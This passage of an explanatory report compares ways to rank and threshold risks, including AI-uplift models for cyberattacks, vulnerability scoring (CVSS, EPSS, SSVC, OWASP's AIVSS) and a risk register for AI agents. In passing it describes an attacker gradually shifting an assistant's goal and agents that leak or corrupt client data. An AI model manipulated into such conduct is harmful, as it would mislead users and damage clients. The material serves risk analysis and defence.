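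He also compares the risk with the UK's National Risk Register, which grades likelihood. If we read its grades as yearly chances, his central estimate moves from the lowest grade (under 0.2%) to the third (1% to 5%), while the reviewers' estimate moves only to the second. His 90% range for the chance with AI help covers four of the five grades.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has built a more detailed conversion for cyberattacks. The ransomware model described earlier is one of nine, which Murray and colleagues built in six steps:

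1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. This can produce hundreds of combinations (560 in their example), so the team selected a small set of realistic and varied ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review.
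4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The team used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks for AI systems.
5. Ask estimators what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

The fifth step links ability to risk. An estimator might see a Cybench task and judge how often a criminal group would succeed if its AI could solve that task, and all easier ones, more than 90% of the time. Asking this about roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that maps test scores to likelihoods. Anyone can then use the curve to find the likelihood for a new model's score without convening the experts again.

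In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. An AI that could solve every task in the tests would raise it considerably further. No single factor explained most of the increase, which came from more attackers or attempts in some scenarios and from more success or damage in others.

Modest changes in several factors can multiply into a large one. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). A framework that tested only whether AI helps an attacker succeed would capture just one of the four increases.

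The evidence for the seven-out-of-nine result is thin. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, while language models did so at scale, with one expert checking their answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. To test whether expert review catches mistakes, they secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and covered the baseline rather than the harder estimates of what AI changes.

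The models' structure also has limits, so they may well understate the worst years even if they overstate some individual factors. The team avoided steps whose outcome would send an attack down a different path, which keeps the models simple but leaves out some connections. If AI draws more attackers towards richer targets, attempts and damage rise together, and multiplying their separate averages understates the loss. For damage, the estimators give a best guess and a plausible range, but a curve fitted to those values gives little information about losses beyond the range. Evidence on cyber losses suggests that much of the total may lie there.

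### Errors in a yes-or-no decision

Errors that affect every entry equally leave a ranking unchanged, but they can reverse a threshold decision. Suppose a company will not accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's estimate of 1.05% with AI help is above that limit, so the company adds safeguards. But every figure in his model depends on how many people would try to start an epidemic, which nobody can observe. If his estimate of that number is four times too high, the true chances are about 0.04% without AI help and 0.26% with it, and the company is within its limit.

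The ratio between the two chances is still seven, so this error would not affect a limit on the relative increase, such as "no more than three times the baseline". But such a limit would treat a rise from one in a billion to seven in a billion as a breach, so it works only for risks whose baseline is already a concern.

The company's decision also depends on which summary of an uncertain estimate it compares with the limit. The table uses Righetti's estimate of expected deaths with AI help and the same bell curve as before. In the last column, the company acts if there is more than a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit.

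| Limit on expected deaths a year | Median (14,000) | Mean (58,000) | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Act | Act | 58%: act |
| 30,000 | Don't act | Act | 33%: act |
| 100,000 | Don't act | Don't act | 12%: act |
| 400,000 | Don't act | Don't act | 2%: don't act |

At a limit of 30,000 deaths, the company's choice between the median and the mean decides whether it acts. At 100,000, even the mean is below the limit, so only a company that acts on small chances of exceeding it would add safeguards. A framework that sets a limit of "30,000 expected deaths" without specifying which summary statistic to use leaves most of the decision unresolved. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" test for Astra resembles the last column with a very low tolerance, although OpenAI applied it to an ability instead of a number of deaths.

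Adding more estimators would not resolve this if they all shared the same wrong belief about how many people would try.

### Triggers based on ability or on risk

Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model during training or before release, when no harm has occurred and there is no frequency to measure. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable, so the developer can run them on every new version. Two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should also get similar scores, whereas Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic spans a factor of 85.

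Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, that treats certain risks as intolerable in principle, whatever their probability. A developer following it would refuse to release a model with certain abilities, however few people might misuse them. This is a reasonable position for the very worst harms, but someone still has to decide which abilities to rule out, and that decision usually involves some view of how likely the harm is.

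Capability thresholds are less objective than they seem. OpenAI treats test scores as indications and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Tests also become outdated quickly, because once a model solves every task, they can't measure how much further its ability goes. The trial in which language models gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory suggests that ability may not lead to harm. A threshold based on a written virology test would have been crossed months before there was any sign of practical help.

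The main weakness is that a capability threshold doesn't measure risk, so a company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it. It also stays in the same place when the world changes. Take the earlier misuse example, with 2,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, and suppose a company sets a risk limit of $1 million a year. The highest acceptable success rate is

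$1,000,000 / (2,000 × $10,000) = 5%

The company can then set its capability threshold at the test score that estimators link to a 5% success rate. If cheap AI tools later raise the number of attempts to 5,000, the highest acceptable success rate falls to 2%, so the old threshold is too lenient. The company would have no reason to notice this if it had recorded only the test score.

Risk thresholds would avoid this problem, but they give the developer, which makes the estimate itself, more room to choose a convenient answer. A small change to one unobservable input can move the estimate across the limit. The safest use of a risk model today is therefore as the reasoning behind a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Publishing the model would let outsiders dispute particular inputs. It would also allow some checking, as Murray and colleagues point out. If a model predicts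 that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses barely change, the model is wrong somewhere.

A risk model can also show how strong safeguards need to be once an AI model crosses the threshold. With Righetti's figures, safeguards would have to remove about 61% of the risk added by AI to lower the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.05% to a limit of 0.5%. With the reviewers' figures, they would have to remove only 20%.

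## Which rule suits which decision?

A capability threshold settles one yes-or-no question at a time. Car makers and software security teams have more experience with long lists of problems, which both used to rank by a single score. Car makers have since replaced that score, and many security teams now use theirs alongside other information.

### Car parts

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list every way a part or process could fail and decide what to do about each. For decades they graded every failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time), then multiplied the grades into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced this number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects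 Analysis* (2023) explains.

AIAG and VDA (2019) object in their slides that the old number weighted the three grades equally and could not distinguish between the many combinations that give 80. For example, a brake failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 4 scores 80, and so does a rattle with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 4.

The team finds the action priority by looking up the three grades in a table. Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection, according to the software company PTC. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* describes the result as a high, medium or low ranking for each action. A high ranking means that the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are enough. After acting, the team must confirm that the action worked.

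The industry had been moving this way for some time. SAE International, an engineering society, played down fixed cut-offs on the risk priority number in a 2009 standard and introduced action priorities in *J1739* (2021).

The case against the old number is sound, but it doesn't show that factories using action priorities have fewer defects. The new tables also contain a value judgement, because they can put a rare brake failure ahead of a common rattle even if the rattles cost more in total. Car makers probably want that, but a company ranking refund mistakes may not.

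### Software flaws

Nearly 40,000 software flaws entered the US National Vulnerability Database between mid-March and December 2025, far more than any team can fix. Security teams use three main systems to choose among them:

- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) grades a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.
- EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.
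- SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree. It asks whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain and how much the organisation depends on the system. The answers lead to an action, such as "track" or "act".

Multiplying an EPSS probability by a CVSS score doesn't give an expected loss, because a CVSS score is only an ordinal grade. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced EPSS, warns against multiplying them for this reason and suggests considering the two together but separately. Multiplication works when both parts have units. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR, a method that combines the frequency of attacks with the size of the losses, each as a range of values.

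Martinuz and Ceravolo's *Ties at the Top* (2026) is the most careful test of CVSS against EPSS. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after it was published and excluded flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already listed as exploited. They then took the top 5% under each system and counted how many CISA listed in the next 180 days. The bracketed figures are the best and worst results from different ways of breaking ties.

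| Flaws published | Picked by each system | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 (3 to 9) | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 (1 to 5) | 3 |

Picking 5% at random would catch about two of the 40, so in 2025 EPSS did far better than chance and CVSS only a little better. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which is better. CVSS gives many flaws the same score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8 for 1,678 places, so the tie-breaking rule (oldest first) determined most of the CVSS list. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list.

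Using both lists didn't help find exploited flaws. Together, the two 2025 lists contained 3,570 flaws and included 19 of the 40 exploited ones, while the top 3,837 by EPSS alone included 20. But this test counts attacks, not damage, so CVSS may still help a team avoid the most damaging attacks.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) tested a combined rule on 28,377 flaws, 90 of which security companies had reported as exploited. The rule flags a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either on CISA's list or has an EPSS probability of at least 8.8%. It flagged about 850 flaws and caught 77 of the 90. The CVSS condition alone flagged 16,182 flaws and caught 81, so the combined rule caught nearly as many exploited flaws while flagging about a twentieth as many in total.

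However, CISA's list alone caught 78 exploited flaws while flagging only about 105 in total. Shimizu and Hashimoto used a copy from the end of the study period, which already included many of the flaws exploited during the study, so their results overstate the performance of any rule that includes the list. The severity condition also discarded eight exploited flaws, and they think two of these may have deserved attention.

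Such results depend heavily on what counts as exploited. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), attackers had exploited 78.5% of the flaws with an EPSS probability of 36% or more, compared with 6.5% of those with a CVSS score of 9.7 or more. Shimizu and Hashimoto found that 4.9% of flaws with an EPSS probability of 8.8% or more had been exploited, while earlier work by EPSS's developers put the figure at 45.5%. The developers used commercial data on millions of attacks, whereas Shimizu and Hashimoto counted only publicly reported cases.

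*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is more critical of EPSS. Of 1,226 flaws on CISA's list, only 19.9% had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before CISA listed them. This criticism is weak, because a good forecast of a rare event should seldom exceed 50%, and triage only requires ranking exploited flaws above the rest. The study also graded 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were exploited. Of those 13, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600.

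The study can't show whether SSVC predicts attacks, because the graders used CISA's list to decide which flaws attackers were exploiting. It does show how much the organisation's own stakes matter, since all 13 exploited flaws landed in the top category when stakes were high and none did when stakes were low.

An EPSS probability also describes attacks anywhere, so it can mislead an organisation with unusual enemies. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015, and the systems disagreed strongly. Power substation equipment gets very low EPSS probabilities because criminals can't easily make money from it, but a hostile state may not care about money. Hellsten and colleagues also converted the 30-day probability *p* to a yearly one with 1 − (1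 − p)^(365/30), which turns 1% into 11.5%. Putting the 30-day figure in a yearly risk register would understate that likelihood about elevenfold.

EPSS is improving. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4, which Martinuz and Ceravolo tested, scored 0.514. Empirical Security builds the model and ran the comparison itself.

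### Flaws in AI agents

The security non-profit OWASP has adapted CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten grades for features that make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. Each grade is 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if no attack is known. M is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

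In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but F is 6.5 and T is 0.97. The result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1, which counts as "High".

All ten of OWASP's examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are "Critical", including an agent that shuts off a city's water supply. OWASP advises users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so those seven tie.

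Likelihood barely affects the scores of the worst flaws. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and an F of 9 scores 9.9 if attackers are using it and 9.7 if no attack is known. Safeguards have a much larger effect, because strong ones cap any flaw's score at 6.7, which is "Medium". So a team that judges its own safeguards strong can move any flaw out of the top two bands, however much harm the flaw could do.

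OWASP's advice on how to respond is more useful than the score. If most of the score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw would do little.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft from the team that publishes SSVC, replaces the formula with a table of 27 combinations of known exploitation, agent autonomy and impact, each rated at three levels. The table assigns each combination one of four actions: defer, fix on schedule, fix ahead of schedule or fix immediately. A flaw with critical impact always gets at least "ahead of schedule". If the agent also has broad autonomy, the action is "immediately" even when no attack is known. This is a severity gate, and likelihood determines how fast to act on flaws that pass it. But 19 of the 27 combinations call for one of the two fastest actions, so a team could still have more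 urgent work than it can do.

### Limits on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries also limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. Analysts plot the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N* and check that the curve stays below the limit. This is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths in place of dollars.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A long-standing Dutch guideline for chemical sites sets the limit for accidents that kill N or more people at 0.001/N² a year, which allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 or more once in 10 million years. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter. Part of the gap arises because the British limit is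 the most the regulator will tolerate, and operators below it must still reduce the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The square in the Dutch formula is a value judgement. It requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be 100 times rarer, so the formula allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. Without the square, the larger accident would have to be ten times rarer, which allows roughly the same expected deaths at every size.

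A limit has to apply to the total for the whole register. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that analysts can make a safety issue look smaller by splitting it into several accidents. Ten scenarios at 0.0001 a year would each meet a limit of 0.0005 a year, but their combined frequency of 0.001 is twice the limit.

### One register under several rules

Suppose a company that runs AI agents has four risks:

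- A: an assistant orders the wrong parts.
- B: an agent exposes a client's confidential files.
- C: an agent corrupts the records of the largest client.
- D: an attacker uses the company's agents to break into all its clients at once.

The company grades frequency and severity from 1 to 5 in tenfold bands, then multiplies the two grades to get a score. The frequency bands run from below 0.01 to above 10 events a year, and the severity bands run from below $10,000 to $10 million or more.

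| Risk | Events a year | Loss per event | Score | Expected loss a year | Chance of losing over $10 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $2,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $100,000 | almost 0% |
| B | 0.2 | $1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $200,000 | almost 0% |
| C | 0.02 | $50 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | $1 million | 2% |
| D | 0.001 | $2 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2 million | 0.1% |

The score ranks B first and ties D with A, although D's expected loss is 20 times A's. Summing the grades doesn't fix this, because A and D would both total 6 and B and C would both total 7. The problem is that the open-ended top severity band holds both a $50 million loss and a $2 billion one. With two more severity grades, D's sum would be 8 and it would rank first.

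If D's estimated frequency is ten times too high, its expected loss falls to $200,000, level with B, and C moves to the top. Even a twofold error would bring D level with C. D's score doesn't change, because D was already in the lowest frequency band. If estimates in the register are typically wrong by a factor of 3.2, as in the earlier model, the company will put C and D in the wrong order 38% of the time.

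Having little data on A matters less. Suppose the figure of 50 a year comes from five wrong orders in the first 36 days, and similar assistants average 20 a year. If the company weights its own rate and the group average equally, the estimate is 35 a year and the expected loss is $70,000. A still ranks last and would overtake B only with over 100 wrong orders a year.

The size of A's losses is a bigger worry than their number. If one wrong order in 500 stops a factory and costs $1 million, the average loss doubles to about $4,000, and A matches B at 50 wrong orders a year. A sample of five wrong orders has a 99% chance of including no such case.

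If the company cares most about the chance of losing over $10 million in a year, C ranks first and D second. For a loss of over $1 billion, only D matters. The averages can hide a risk here too. If one in 50 of B's leaks costs $20 million and the others cost about $600,000, the average is still about $1 million, but B now has a 0.4% yearly chance of a loss above $10 million and ranks above D.

### Matching the rule to the decision

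Expected loss suits A and B, because both will recur and the company can afford them.

A severity gate suits harms that are urgent or irreversible. If the company learns that an agent with access to its largest client's records is malfunctioning, it should switch the agent off before estimating the probability of damage. A gate at $10 million would also give C and D an owner immediately, whatever D's true frequency. But a gate works only if few entries pass it.

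Frequency limits suit decisions about losses that could ruin the company. Suppose the company decides that losses of $10 million or more may happen at most once in 100 years, $100 million or more once in 1,000 years and $1 billion or more once in 10,000 years. C and D together cause a loss of at least $10 million about once in 48 years, about twice as often as the limit allows. D alone causes losses of $1 billion or more ten times as often as allowed. If the estimate of D's frequency is ten times too high, D just meets the $1 billion limit, but C still breaks the $10 million limit.

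When the decision depends on one uncertain number, the company should consider gathering more evidence first. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards, one halving the expected loss from C and the other halving the expected loss from D. The company thinks D's frequency is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0001. The safeguard for C saves $500,000 a year, and the one for D saves either $1 million or $100,000, an average of $550,000. If the company knew the true frequency before choosing, it would save $1 million in one case and $500,000 in the other, an average of $750,000, so the information is worth up to $200,000 a year. A real investigation would settle the question only partly, so it would be worth less, and it shouldn't delay a response to anything urgent.

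### What the response costs and achieves

Ranking risks by size does not account for the cost of reducing them. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the same number of flaws with each scoring system, but they note that equal numbers of flaws don't necessarily cost the same to repair. The table gives hypothetical safeguards for the four risks.

| Risk | Cost of safeguard a year | Cut in frequency | Loss prevented a year | Loss prevented per dollar |
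|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 90% | $90,000 | $3.00 |
| B | $100,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $1.00 |
| C | $400,000 | 50% | $500,000 | $1.25 |
| D | $1.6 million | 20% | $400,000 | $0.25 |

With a budget of $500,000, the company does best to pay for A and C, which together prevent $590,000 in losses a year. A ranks last by expected loss but first by loss prevented per dollar. If the company spent the whole budget on D, it would prevent about $125,000 a year, assuming a partial safeguard works in proportion to its cost.

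D still breaks the limit on billion-dollar losses, so the company needs a different response. It could give each agent access to only one client's systems, which might cap the loss at $100 million. If it does, and the extra work costs $600,000 a year, the change prevents $1.9 million a year, or about $3.20 per dollar spent. It also removes the billion-dollar loss, whatever the true frequency is. If the frequency estimate is ten times too high, the change prevents only $190,000 a year and costs more than it saves. The company would then be paying mainly for protection against ruin, which may still be worth it.

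In incident triage, the main constraint is the responders' time. Suppose one live fault costs $30,000 a day and takes the team five days to repair, while another costs $10,000 a day and takes one day. Repairing the larger one first loses 5 × $30,000 + 6 × $10,000 = $210,000. Repairing the smaller one first loses 1 × $10,000 + 6 × $30,000 = $190,000. The team should divide each fault's daily cost by its repair time and start with the highest result. This rule works for harm that builds up steadily, but an agent that might delete a database tonight has to be stopped first.
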